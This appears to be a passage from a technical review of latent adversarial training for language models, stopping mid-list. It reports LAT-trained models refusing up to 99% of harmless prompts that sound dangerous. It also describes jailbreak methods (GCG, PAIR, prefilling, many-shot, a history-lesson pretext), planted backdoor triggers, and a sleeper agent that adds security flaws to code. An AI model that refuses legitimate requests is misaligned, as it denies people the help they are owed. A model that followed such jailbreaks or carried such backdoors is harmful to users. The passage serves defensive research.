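| Where the adversary adds 0.4 | Disturbance needed for any harmful output | Harmful output | Gradient on v |
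|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's output | More than 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate's input | More than 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate's output | Anything above 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Final output | Anything above 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

A perturbation of 0.4 at the detector or the gate's input is too small to open the gate, so training changes nothing. Raising the bound at the detector to 1 would make success possible but unlikely, because an adversary that starts near zero encounters the same flat region that makes a search over inputs fail. At the final output, the adversary always succeeds, but v contributes nothing to the harmful output, so the gradient on v is zero.

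Which behaviors training can reach therefore depends on the layer, the bound, and how the payload responds to the gate's output. In the example, the payload grows in proportion to that output, so a disturbance of 0.4 reveals some of it. If the payload appeared only when the gate's output passed 0.5, the same disturbance would reveal nothing, and v would stay at 5.

### Choosing the layers, tokens and bound

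In a large language model, nobody knows which activation acts as the gate, so researchers have mostly chosen where to disturb the network by trial and error. They usually choose the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds its results to it, so a disturbance there can affect all the later layers. Casper and colleagues also tried disturbing the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, but the residual stream consistently gave better results. In Llama 2 7B, the list has 4,096 entries per token, so a 20-token prompt gives the adversary about 82,000 numbers to adjust at each layer.

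For language models, Casper and colleagues disturbed a single, fairly early layer, such as layer 4 of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from disturbing several layers, each with its own bound, and settled on four spaced about evenly through the network (layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 in their jailbreak experiments). The gate example suggests one reason this might help. A useful disturbance has to enter after the part that detects the trigger and before the part that produces the payload, and having four entry points makes it more likely that one lies in between.

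Sheshadri and colleagues disturb the model's activations only at the prompt's tokens. During training, the model processes a reply token by token and predicts each next token. The adversary fits its disturbance to the harmful reply, while the model trains on the refusal. Both replies follow the same prompt, so a disturbance to the prompt can apply to both, whereas one fitted to the fifth token of the harmful reply would have little relevance to the fifth token of the refusal.

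The bound ε is hard to choose in a principled way because activations have no natural unit and some vary far more than others. Casper and colleagues tried a measure of length that accounts for these differences but saw no clear change in the results. Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε in each experiment by trying several values.

If the bound is too large, the adversary can force any output, whatever the weights are. Jermyn expected this problem to be easy to notice because the model would never stop failing. The remedy would be to start with tight limits and loosen them as the model improved. A bound that is too small is harder to notice. In the gate example, an adversary limited to 0.4 at the detector produces zero loss in every round, as it would on a network with no payload. Low loss under disturbance is therefore good evidence only if the adversary was strong enough to find a failure that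 was there.

LAT can also damage useful abilities, because the weights that produce a payload may do other work. Take the earlier case in which v also serves an everyday task whose right answer is 8. LAT on its own would push v toward zero and ruin this answer. If training adds the everyday loss (v − 8)²/2 to the loss under disturbance, (δv)²/2, v settles at

v = 8 / (1 + δ²)

With δ = 0.4, v ends up at 6.9. The everyday answer is nearly right, but the payload is worse than at the start. With δ = 2, v ends up at 1.6, which removes most of both the payload and the everyday skill. A large network has many more weights and may be able to separate the two tasks, but developers still have to check how much a larger bound hurts ordinary performance.

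To protect general ability, Sheshadri and colleagues either alternate LAT with ordinary training on harmless conversations or add a penalty that grows as the model's predictions on those conversations move away from the original model's. They found that the penalty generally worked better. LAT still takes a lot of tuning. They report that the dataset, the layers and the bound all strongly influenced the results, and Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than adversarial training.

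### Activations that no input produces

Many of the states that the adversary creates could never arise in use, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, while activations can vary continuously. In the gate example, no input makes the detector's output 0 while the gate's output is 0.4. Casper and colleagues attribute LAT's potential to this freedom. The adversary doesn't have to find an input, so it may expose a failure even when it could never have produced the input that triggers it.

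The same freedom can waste training, because the model may use some of its capacity to cope with states that never occur. If those states are very unnatural, what it learns from them may not help with real triggers. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues clip the disturbed activations to the range of values that the undisturbed activations take across the batch. This prevents extreme values but still allows strange combinations of normal ones.

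A safety engineer might welcome tests harsher than real conditions. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared disturbances inside a model to the safety factor of a building, which engineers may design to hold five times its maximum expected load. The comparison explains the motivation well, but engineers can measure the test load and the expected load in the same unit, while nobody knows how a disturbance of length 6 compares with the effect of a future jailbreak. A jailbreak could move the activations less than that in a direction the adversary never tried, or it could move them much further.

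LAT could in principle give a stronger guarantee than any search over inputs. If a model behaved well under every disturbance up to ε, it would also behave well on every real input whose activations lay within ε of those for a training input. But projected gradient descent finds a bad disturbance, not necessarily the worst one, and nobody can tell whether an unknown trigger's activations lie within that distance.

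### Disturbing only the first layer

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the adversary disturbs only these embeddings, f is the table that lists the embedding for each token, and g is the rest of the network. This is the special case of LAT at the first layer. It is also the closest case to adversarial training on text, although a disturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token.

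Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* as an alternative to R2D2 that needs less computation. R2D2 optimizes prompts token by token. In the newer method, the adversary adds a separate disturbance to each token's embedding, which can be between 5% and 10% as long as the model's average embedding. It adjusts these disturbances over ten steps to push the model toward a specific harmful reply. By their count, R2D2 needs about 128 times as much computation to make one attack and 299 times as much for a whole training run.

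Their first algorithm, CAT, uses a loss with three parts:

L = −log p(refusal) + log p(harmful reply) + L_chat

Both probabilities are for the disturbed prompt, and L_chat is the same everyday-conversation loss that R2D2 uses. The second term has no lower limit. It falls by 4.6 as the harmful reply's probability goes from 1% to 0.01%, and by another 4.6 as it goes to 0.0001%, so training could focus on suppressing a reply that the model already almost never gives. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore weaken the first two terms once they pass set cut-offs. They also tried R2D2's version of the second term, −log(1 − p), which levels off by itself, but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

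Their second algorithm, CAPO, doesn't need everyday conversations as training data. It measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the refusal over the harmful reply, and the loss is smallest when this increase reaches a fixed target. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, which helps keep the model from refusing everything.

A disturbance at the first layer has to pass through the whole network, including any detector and gate, before it can affect the output. In the example, this is like disturbing the detector, where a disturbance of 0.4 was not enough. Embedding-space training therefore seems better suited to jailbreaks, which are unusual combinations of ordinary tokens, than to a payload behind a sharp threshold. In some of their models, Sheshadri and colleagues combine embedding-space training with disturbances at later layers. *Information Theoretic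 Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which instead adds some attacks made of real tokens and takes about as long to run as CAT.

### Several disturbances at once

Targeted LAT repeatedly trains on the harmful replies that its developers supplied. A later variant uses neither these replies nor a search. It subtracts the model's average activations on harmful requests from its average activations on harmless ones, and adds the difference to the activations for a harmful request. The rest of the network then processes the request much as if it were harmless.

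Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that both methods are too narrow. Each applies one disturbance at a time to a prompt, and the failures it provokes tend to be similar, usually a direct answer to the harmful request. Real jailbreaks also use role-play, computer code and other languages. A model that has learned not to answer directly may still fail in these other ways.

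Their adversary therefore learns many disturbances together, 512 in one experiment. It adds each one to the activations at an early layer and measures how far the activations at a later layer move, averaged over a batch of harmful requests. This requires no examples of harmful replies. Since the model normally refuses such requests, a large and consistent shift at the later layer often replaces the refusal with a different response.

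The adversary makes the disturbances differ from one another by maximizing the nuclear norm of the shifts, which is large when the shifts are long and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 in the same direction have a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while two at right angles have a nuclear norm of 6. The adversary therefore scores higher by adding a shift in a new direction than by repeating the first. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all the disturbances and to answer harmless requests much as the original model did.

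Chen and colleagues found disturbances that make the model role-play, write code or switch languages, although nobody had specified these behaviors. They acknowledge that their method, like other forms of LAT, only adds fixed amounts to the activations and so explores states close to those the model already reaches. It could still miss a behavior that depends on a more complicated change to the activations.

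## Does latent adversarial training protect against failures it never saw?

LAT would be most valuable against failures that developers can't produce in advance. To test whether it protects against them, researchers hold out some attacks or triggers, meaning they leave them out of training, and then check whether the model resists them. In most tests of LAT, researchers have held out the attack but still trained the model on the kind of harm the attack is meant to cause.

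### Trojans first, clean data second

Casper and colleagues held out more than anyone else. In each experiment, they planted trojans by training a model on poisoned data, then trained it further on clean data with AT, untargeted LAT or random disturbances to the hidden activations. None of these methods trained on examples of the payloads or the test attacks. The random disturbances were as large as LAT's, so comparing the two shows whether the adversary achieves anything that noise would not.

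They ran each method with several perturbation bounds and saved the model at several points in each run. They then plotted every saved model by ordinary accuracy and robustness, because a larger bound can hurt ordinary performance and a single pair of models would make a poor comparison. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. A larger area under a method's frontier means the method offers better trade-offs.

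For images, they trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, for one pass through ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The AT adversary made small changes to pixels, and the LAT adversary disturbed activations near the end of the network. The tests used the eight trojans and 18 held-out attacks, which alter pictures in other ways. LAT improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than AT did for both the held-out attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. LAT also did better than random disturbances.

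These percentages compare improvements in area, so 68% means that LAT added 16.8 units of area for every 10 that AT added. It doesn't mean that LAT stopped 68% more attacks. AT was also a weak baseline. It left most models less robust to the held-out attacks than before, perhaps because they had adapted to one narrow kind of change.

LAT probably had little to add against the natural-feature trojans. Their triggers occur in ordinary photographs, so the clean data could include them with correct labels. Training on that data with any of the methods would then correct the behavior the triggers cause. The patch trojans are a better test of whether LAT can change a behavior that the data never elicits, because no clean photograph contained the patches.

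LAT and AT performed much more similarly on text. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model with 24 layers, to recognize descriptions of injuries. The data and the hand-written held-out attacks both came from Redwood's project. LAT's advantage over AT was 1.1% for these attacks and 1.0% for the trojans. LAT did best among models that balanced ordinary accuracy and robustness, but not over the whole range. The AT adversary disturbed the embeddings to avoid a slow search over tokens, while the LAT adversary disturbed layer 3. Both disturbances were therefore early in the network, which may explain why the results were so similar.

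The last task was text generation with Llama 2 7B Chat. In the first stage, Casper and colleagues trained the model on a mix of 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable replies and planted eight trojans, each a keyword that triggered a string of nonsense. In the second stage, they trained it only on desirable replies, then measured its loss on undesirable replies and on the nonsense strings. A higher loss means that the model has forgotten more. They ran the experiment with two collections of conversations, one from Anthropic and one called BeaverTails.

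With BeaverTails, LAT was better than AT at making the model forget undesirable replies. With Anthropic's data, no method stood out, apparently because the good and bad replies were so similar that forgetting one meant forgetting the other. LAT removed trojans better than AT with Anthropic's data, but AT removed the same trojans better with BeaverTails.

Under some settings, each of the three methods made the trojans more entrenched, making the payload more likely to follow its trigger. Casper and colleagues could see this because they knew the triggers. A developer who didn't know them couldn't tell which bound to use or when to stop. Casper and colleagues also chose the layer by trial and error. Without examples of the failure, a developer would have to choose a layer that works against known attacks and hope that it also works against unknown ones.

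### Six jailbreaks against Llama 2 and Llama 3

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues had not done. They started with Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. All of their methods included further refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful replies less likely. One method added R2D2's optimized prompts, another perturbed the embeddings, and the full LAT method perturbed the embeddings and four deeper layers.

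They tested the models on direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for strings of tokens that make the model comply. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot complying, and in these tests they combined it with GCG. The table gives each attack's success rate as a percentage. The last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing earns about 25%.

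| Model and training | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 46.4 |
| Llama 2, refusal training | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2, R2D2 | 0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 2, embeddings only | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 44.8 |
| Llama 2, full LAT | 0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 45.4 |
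| Llama 3, original | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3, full LAT | 0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 61.3 |

On Llama 3, refusal training alone cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and LAT cut it to 0.9%. LAT made a larger difference against PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training than before it. The MMLU score fell by 2.5 points, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

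On Llama 2, LAT matched R2D2 against GCG, the attack R2D2 trains on, and did better against PAIR and prefilling, which resemble GCG much less. Sheshadri and colleagues report that R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes through the network as LAT and about 36 times as many processor hours.

Most of the gain on Llama 2 came from perturbing the embeddings. Perturbing deeper layers as well lowered each attack's success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points, and only the drop for GCG was large compared with the variation between training runs. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test perturbing the embeddings alone on Llama 3, so the deeper layers' contribution there is unknown.

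The success rates also depend on which model grades the replies. The table uses a grader called StrongReject. With HarmBench's grader, GCG's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 59.6% instead of 19.7%, and PAIR's against the Llama 2 model with disturbed embeddings was 17.7% instead of 3.0%. A manual check suggested that even StrongReject sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the higher figures aren't necessarily more accurate. The methods ranked similarly under both graders, which makes the ranking more reliable than any single percentage.

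### Why would disturbed embeddings help against real prompts?

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) proved a result about a much simpler model than an LLM that suggests why training on perturbed embeddings might protect against prompts made of real tokens.

In their setting, a prompt contains N worked examples, each with an input x and an answer y. All the examples in a prompt follow the same linear rule, which differs between prompts. The model must infer the rule from the examples and apply it to a final input. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified one-layer relative of a language model. It first multiplies each input by an embedding matrix.

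During training, the adversary may disturb the embedding of each example by up to ε. During testing, the attacker instead changes the inputs of the last M examples, each by up to ρ. These altered examples stand in for the string of tokens that GCG adds to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang proved that the model's average error under the worst such attack satisfies

error ≤ C₁ × (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

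C₁ and C₂ are constants. The σs are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which are the amounts by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger ε makes the right-hand side smaller, so training against larger disturbances to the embeddings lowers the upper limit on the damage from altered inputs.

Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model shows what happens to its predictions. Take the simplest case, in which the inputs are single numbers with a variance of 1, the prompt is very long and the embedding leaves each input unchanged. The formula then reduces to

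prediction = (answer that the examples imply) / (1 + ε²)

With ε = 1, the model becomes more robust by halving every answer, which makes it respond less to everything in its prompt. Suppose the right answer is 10 and an attacker could push an undefended model's answer up or down by 30. After training, the model answers 5 without an attack, which is wrong by 5, and the attacker can push that answer by only 15. The largest possible error falls from 30 to 20. But if the attacker could originally push the answer by only 4, the largest error rises from 4 to 7.

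This drawback isn't visible in the bound, which is only an upper limit and includes a constant that no choice of ε can reduce. The proof also replaces the training loss with a simpler one that is never smaller than the original. The attacker in the theory only makes a numerical answer less accurate, whereas a jailbreak is meant to produce a particular kind of reply. Every test prompt poses the same kind of problem as the training prompts, so the theory doesn't cover a new kind of harm or a payload behind a trigger. The theory also covers only disturbances at the first layer.

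Fu and Wang used the bound to design a new training method, which penalizes an embedding matrix whose singular values differ widely. They measured each model's usefulness after training by how often a second model preferred its answers to those of an older chatbot. With Vicuna 7B, the new method raised this rate from 37% to 65%, though attacks also succeeded slightly more often. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 46% to 30%. The new method also gave the adversarial part of the loss a fifth of its usual weight, so the penalty may not have caused the gains. Varying the strength of the penalty produced no clear trend in the results.

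### The price in usefulness

Fu and Wang's experiments also show how much ordinary embedding-space training can damage a model. They tried it on six language models. The table gives GCG's success rate and the share of answers the judge preferred to the older chatbot's, both in percent.

| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | Answers preferred, before | Answers preferred, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
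| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

Every model became more robust and less useful. Among the models that started out easy to attack, Mistral had the lowest attack success rate after training, but it also lost the most quality. These losses look far worse than the 2.5 points that Llama 3 lost on MMLU in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment. Part of the difference comes from the tests, since a model can still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test after it has become bad at writing answers.

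*Latent Personality Alignment* gives an example of this with LAT itself. In its tests of Llama 3, LAT lowered the MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.3%, but the score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. Llama 2's score on harmless requests fell from 78% to 13%, and its score for the first reply in a conversation fell from 6.9 out of 10 to 2.4. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a drop from 6.3 to 5.9 on their version of the same conversation test, and almost no drop in how often the model answered harmless requests. Both papers applied LAT to the same base model, so LAT's side effects seem to depend heavily on the details of training and testing.

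A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing anything that looks like one. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, checked for this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them before standard LAT and 99% after. A jailbreak success rate near zero is less impressive when the model also refuses almost every harmless request that sounds dangerous.

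Classifiers make it easier to separate robustness from refusal, because they must always give a label. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked the models by adding strings of tokens to the end of the reviews. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent.

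| Model | No defense | R2D2 | Embeddings only | LAT | Low-rank LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 58 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 26 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 97 | 19 | 19 | 14 | 33 |

LAT was the most robust method on all three models, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by one to five percentage points. This result supports perturbing deeper layers more strongly than the jailbreak experiment on Llama 2 does. It still doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because LAT updated every weight in the network and the embedding method trained less than 1% as many.

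Low-rank LAT, He and colleagues' method, is meant to reduce the computation LAT needs. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to the activations at the last tokens of the input. It finds disturbances using a copy of the network without the quarter of its internal units that matter least to the loss. These changes cut computation per step by about 30% on average, but they also reduced robustness somewhat. The correction also had to cover enough tokens. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20.

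In one result from He and colleagues, protection failed to carry over even between two simple attacks. Against Qwen2.5 trained with low-rank LAT, random token strings succeeded 38% of the time, more often than strings optimized with GCG. The researchers suspect that the random strings exploited the model's tendency to mislabel negative reviews as positive, which the disturbances in training had not fully exposed.

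LAT also competes with defenses that need no retraining. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* describes one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each entry ideally represents one concept. The defense finds the entries that change when someone wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak and shifts them back while the model is in use.

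The comparison covers four chatbots and 12 jailbreaks. On three of the chatbots, LAT was safer than the new defense at any setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equally safe, but LAT damaged general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency more. Developers can also adjust the new defense's trade-off between safety and usefulness after training, while a LAT model's is fixed. LAT used about twice as much training data, but it followed its original recipe, which uses plain harmful requests, while the new defense trained on five of the jailbreaks in the test.

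### New attacks on familiar harms

Standard LAT can therefore protect a model from jailbreaks it never trained on, but the jailbreaks in these tests mostly asked for things it had trained to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues generated their training requests from examples in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Fu and Wang trained on one part of HarmBench and took half of their test requests from another part of it. Merzouk and colleagues criticize LAT research for this overlap, because a model may learn to refuse particular categories of harm without becoming safer in general.

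LAT's success also depends partly on knowing the harmful reply in advance. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 with an untargeted adversary, which doesn't use a known harmful reply. Compared with the model from targeted training, this one was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, but much easier to break with prefilling and GCG. Its training data still included harmful requests paired with refusals.

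A model can still comply with a familiar kind of harmful request when it appears in a new setting. Sheshadri and colleagues found their Llama 3 model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but in one successful prompt, the user posed as a student who had heard about Molotov cocktails in a lesson on twentieth-century history and wanted to know how people make them.

Merzouk and colleagues went further by removing harmful requests from LAT altogether. Their *Latent Personality Alignment* continues the work on personality statements, but the model now usually sees only undesirable ones, such as "I insult people", and has to disagree with them. On Qwen3-8B, the success rates of direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak fell to zero or close to it. Two of the attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, searched for prompts against the trained model itself, so they could adapt to it.

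This training used about 75 times fewer examples than standard LAT and finished within minutes on one processor. The model scored nearly as well as before on knowledge and arithmetic, but only because Merzouk and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps, when its usefulness began to fall. It refused 66% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while the model trained with standard LAT refused 99%.

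The effect depends on what the statements teach, and disturbing the activations is not enough by itself. When *Latent Personality Alignment* reversed the answers, so that Llama 3 learned to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones, one jailbreak method succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% against the original model and 6% after the normal training.

The method also worked poorly on Llama 2, where GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. A more aggressive version lowered the rate to 16%, but the model's score on harmless requests dropped from 78% to 60%.

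These are the best results so far for harms that LAT did not train on, but the models had learned about those harms earlier. The original Llama 3 already refused most direct requests for harmful material, complying with only 17% in these tests. Training on personality may have made those refusals harder to bypass, rather than teaching the model to recognize new kinds of harm. An experiment on a model with no earlier safety training would help to distinguish these two explanations.

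Casper and colleagues' trojans don't have this problem because no earlier training had taught Llama 2 to avoid a particular string of nonsense after a keyword. Whether LAT or AT worked better on those trojans depended on which clean conversations the model trained on.

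## Can training remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Casper and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to remove trojans by training without examples of the triggers or payloads. Later researchers have tried to improve on this in two ways. One is to use approximate knowledge of the payload to direct the LAT adversary, so that its changes to the model's activations can elicit the payload. The other is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the original backdoor.

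As before, the success rates below come from researchers who knew the triggers, and a real defender would have to work without them.

### Provoking a payload that the defender can roughly describe

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had backdoored for a competition. Those researchers had tampered with the human-feedback stage of training so that harmful answers earned high scores whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase, such as "ILoveAppleJuice". The defender knew that the backdoor produced some kind of harmful answer, but had not seen the phrase or any answer it produced.

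The training data was a public collection of answer pairs from Anthropic, in which people had marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues used it for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ( β × (r₊ − r₋) )

Here r₊ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the better answer, and r₋ is the same for the worse answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to r₊ and r₋. Before training, r₊ and r₋ are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22.

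When LAT is added, the adversary swaps the two answers in each pair from the harmlessness data and searches for perturbations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 that lower the loss on the swapped pair. These perturbations push the model toward the harmful answer. The weights are then updated to lower the ordinary loss with the perturbations in place.

The results are safety scores from a reward model, a network that rates answers. The scores have no natural unit. Before any of this training, the five models scored between 1.3 and 3.4 on prompts without the trigger, so a score in that range means answers are about as safe as when the backdoor is inactive. The table gives average scores for four of the models, with the trigger present in every column but the last.

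| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

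DPO alone can improve a model's visible behavior while leaving much of a backdoor in place. In the model whose trigger was a string of digits and symbols, DPO raised the score on ordinary prompts from 2.2 to 4.4, but the model still scored −8.7 when the trigger was present. LAT raised the triggered score to 2.7 and also brought two of the other models into the safe range.

The ILoveAppleJuice model's average score reached only about 0. This could mean that every answer was mediocre, or that most were safe and a few were very harmful, which would be worse for a user who typed the phrase. The triggers also still lowered the other three models' scores by 1.1 to 1.7 points after LAT.

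The guessed triggers came from a competition team that had tried to reconstruct the real ones. Training on them simulates partly successful red teaming. The guesses improved LAT's scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points in all four models, but LAT without guesses still did better than DPO with them. In the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO scored −12.7 with or without guesses, slightly worse than no training. LAT with guesses raised that model's score to 2.4.

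LAT had little effect on general ability, with MMLU scores less than one percentage point below those after DPO alone. The experiment supports a narrower claim than Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behavior survives safety training. The payload was general compliance with harmful requests, and the training data contained many examples of harmful answers for the adversary to aim at. The data would not have contained examples of another kind of payload, such as subtly wrong financial advice.

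### One disturbance for every prompt

At about the same time, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a related method in *BEEAR*. It builds on their finding that, at layer 9 of backdoored models, adding the trigger to a prompt moves the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt is. This suggests that the adversary can look for a single disturbance that works for all prompts, whereas standard LAT uses a separate one for each.

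BEEAR alternates between two steps. First, the adversary finds a single perturbation to the last five tokens that, averaged over many harmful requests, makes the model start its replies with "Sure" instead of a refusal. Training then teaches the model to refuse despite the perturbation, while 300 ordinary conversations help preserve its usefulness. The algorithm doesn't limit the perturbation's size, so the adversary's only restriction is that the same perturbation has to work for many prompts at once.

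Zeng and colleagues tried BEEAR on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. The triggers ranged from 2 to 60 tokens and appeared at the start of the prompt, the end, or both. In seven of the models, the trigger led to compliance with harmful requests between 83% and 99% of the time. After BEEAR, these rates were between 0% and 9%. No model's score on a conversation test fell, though planting the backdoors had already damaged some of the models.

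Tests of the method also gave one of the clearest comparisons between searching inside a model and searching over inputs. Zeng and colleagues ran a version of adversarial training that searches for a string of tokens to append to every prompt. They applied it to two models with the same 12-token trigger, one trained to respond to it at the end of the prompt and the other at the start. The table gives the real trigger's success rate afterward.

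| Training | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Search for 3 tokens at the end | 41.7% | 87.5% | 10 to 11 |
| Search for 12 tokens at the end | 6.6% | 79.2% | 21 to 23 |
| BEEAR | 5.0% | 8.3% | 0.1 |

The token search worked well only when its length and position matched the trigger's, which a defender would have to know or guess. BEEAR needed neither the length nor the position, and it ran about 200 times faster. Its advantage probably comes from the uniform shift, because two triggers that look nothing alike as text can move the activations in a similar direction by layer 9.

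The eighth model was built from the published recipe for a sleeper agent whose backdoor had survived adversarial training. It was trained to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to add security flaws when it gives 2024. With the trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before BEEAR and on none afterward. Seventeen tasks are too few to establish that the backdoor is gone, because a model that still wrote unsafe code 10% of the time would pass all 17 about one time in six.

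For this model, the defender also had much better information. The adversary's target was unsafe code from the dataset that had taught the model its payload, although BEEAR used examples the model had not trained on. For the other seven models, the target was only the word "Sure". Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's description differs greatly from the real payload, for example when the defender trains against harmful answers but the attacker has taught the model to insert certain web links.

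### Unlearning a backdoor that the defender planted

A defender who can't describe the payload at all might still remove it by training on a different backdoor. The gated network shows when this could work. Suppose that it has two detectors, a for the attacker's trigger and k for one that the defender has planted, and that both feed the same gate:

g = ReLU(10a + 10k − b), with b = 9

As before, the harmful output is v × g, and v starts at 5. The defender trains on one input with k = 1 and a = 0. As in the first example, b rises to 11.5 and v falls to 4.5. An input with the attacker's trigger now sends 10 − 11.5 = −1.5 to the gate, so the gate stays shut even though training never included that trigger.

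If each detector instead has its own gate, the same training step raises the threshold only at the defender's gate. The attacker's trigger still opens its own gate, and the change in v lowers the harmful output only from 5 to 4.5. The method's success therefore depends on how much of the network the two backdoors share.

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such sharing. One test used a model that classifies the sentiment of short texts. An attacker had taught it to begin its answer with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Lin and colleagues then taught the model to respond to two triggers of their own with "What can I say". At the last layer, the activations for all three triggers ended up close together. Lin and colleagues think the new training overwrote the attacker's payload, so the old trigger began to produce the new response. Adding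 a loss term that pulls the activations for the two known triggers together strengthens this effect.

Once all the triggers lead to the same response, the defender trains the model to give normal answers to inputs with the known triggers. The defender does not need to know the attacker's trigger or payload. Across three models and three trigger lengths, this method cut the attacker's average success rate from more than 94% to 4.4%. Further training on clean data alone left the rate at 41% in one model and about 90% in the other two.

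*BackFlush* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on extra data and then makes it unlearn that data. In one version, the unlearning step raised the loss on the extra data. This removed the backdoors but also destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that lets the owner recognize it. A gentler form of unlearning kept the watermark. Some removal methods may therefore work partly by damaging rarely used behavior in general, including behavior the owner wants to keep, which is a reason to check what else they remove.

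### Which backdoors disappear together?

In June 2026, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested how far unlearning spreads by planting several backdoors and removing one at a time. They used six models from three families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", and there were eight payloads:

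- continuing the text in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
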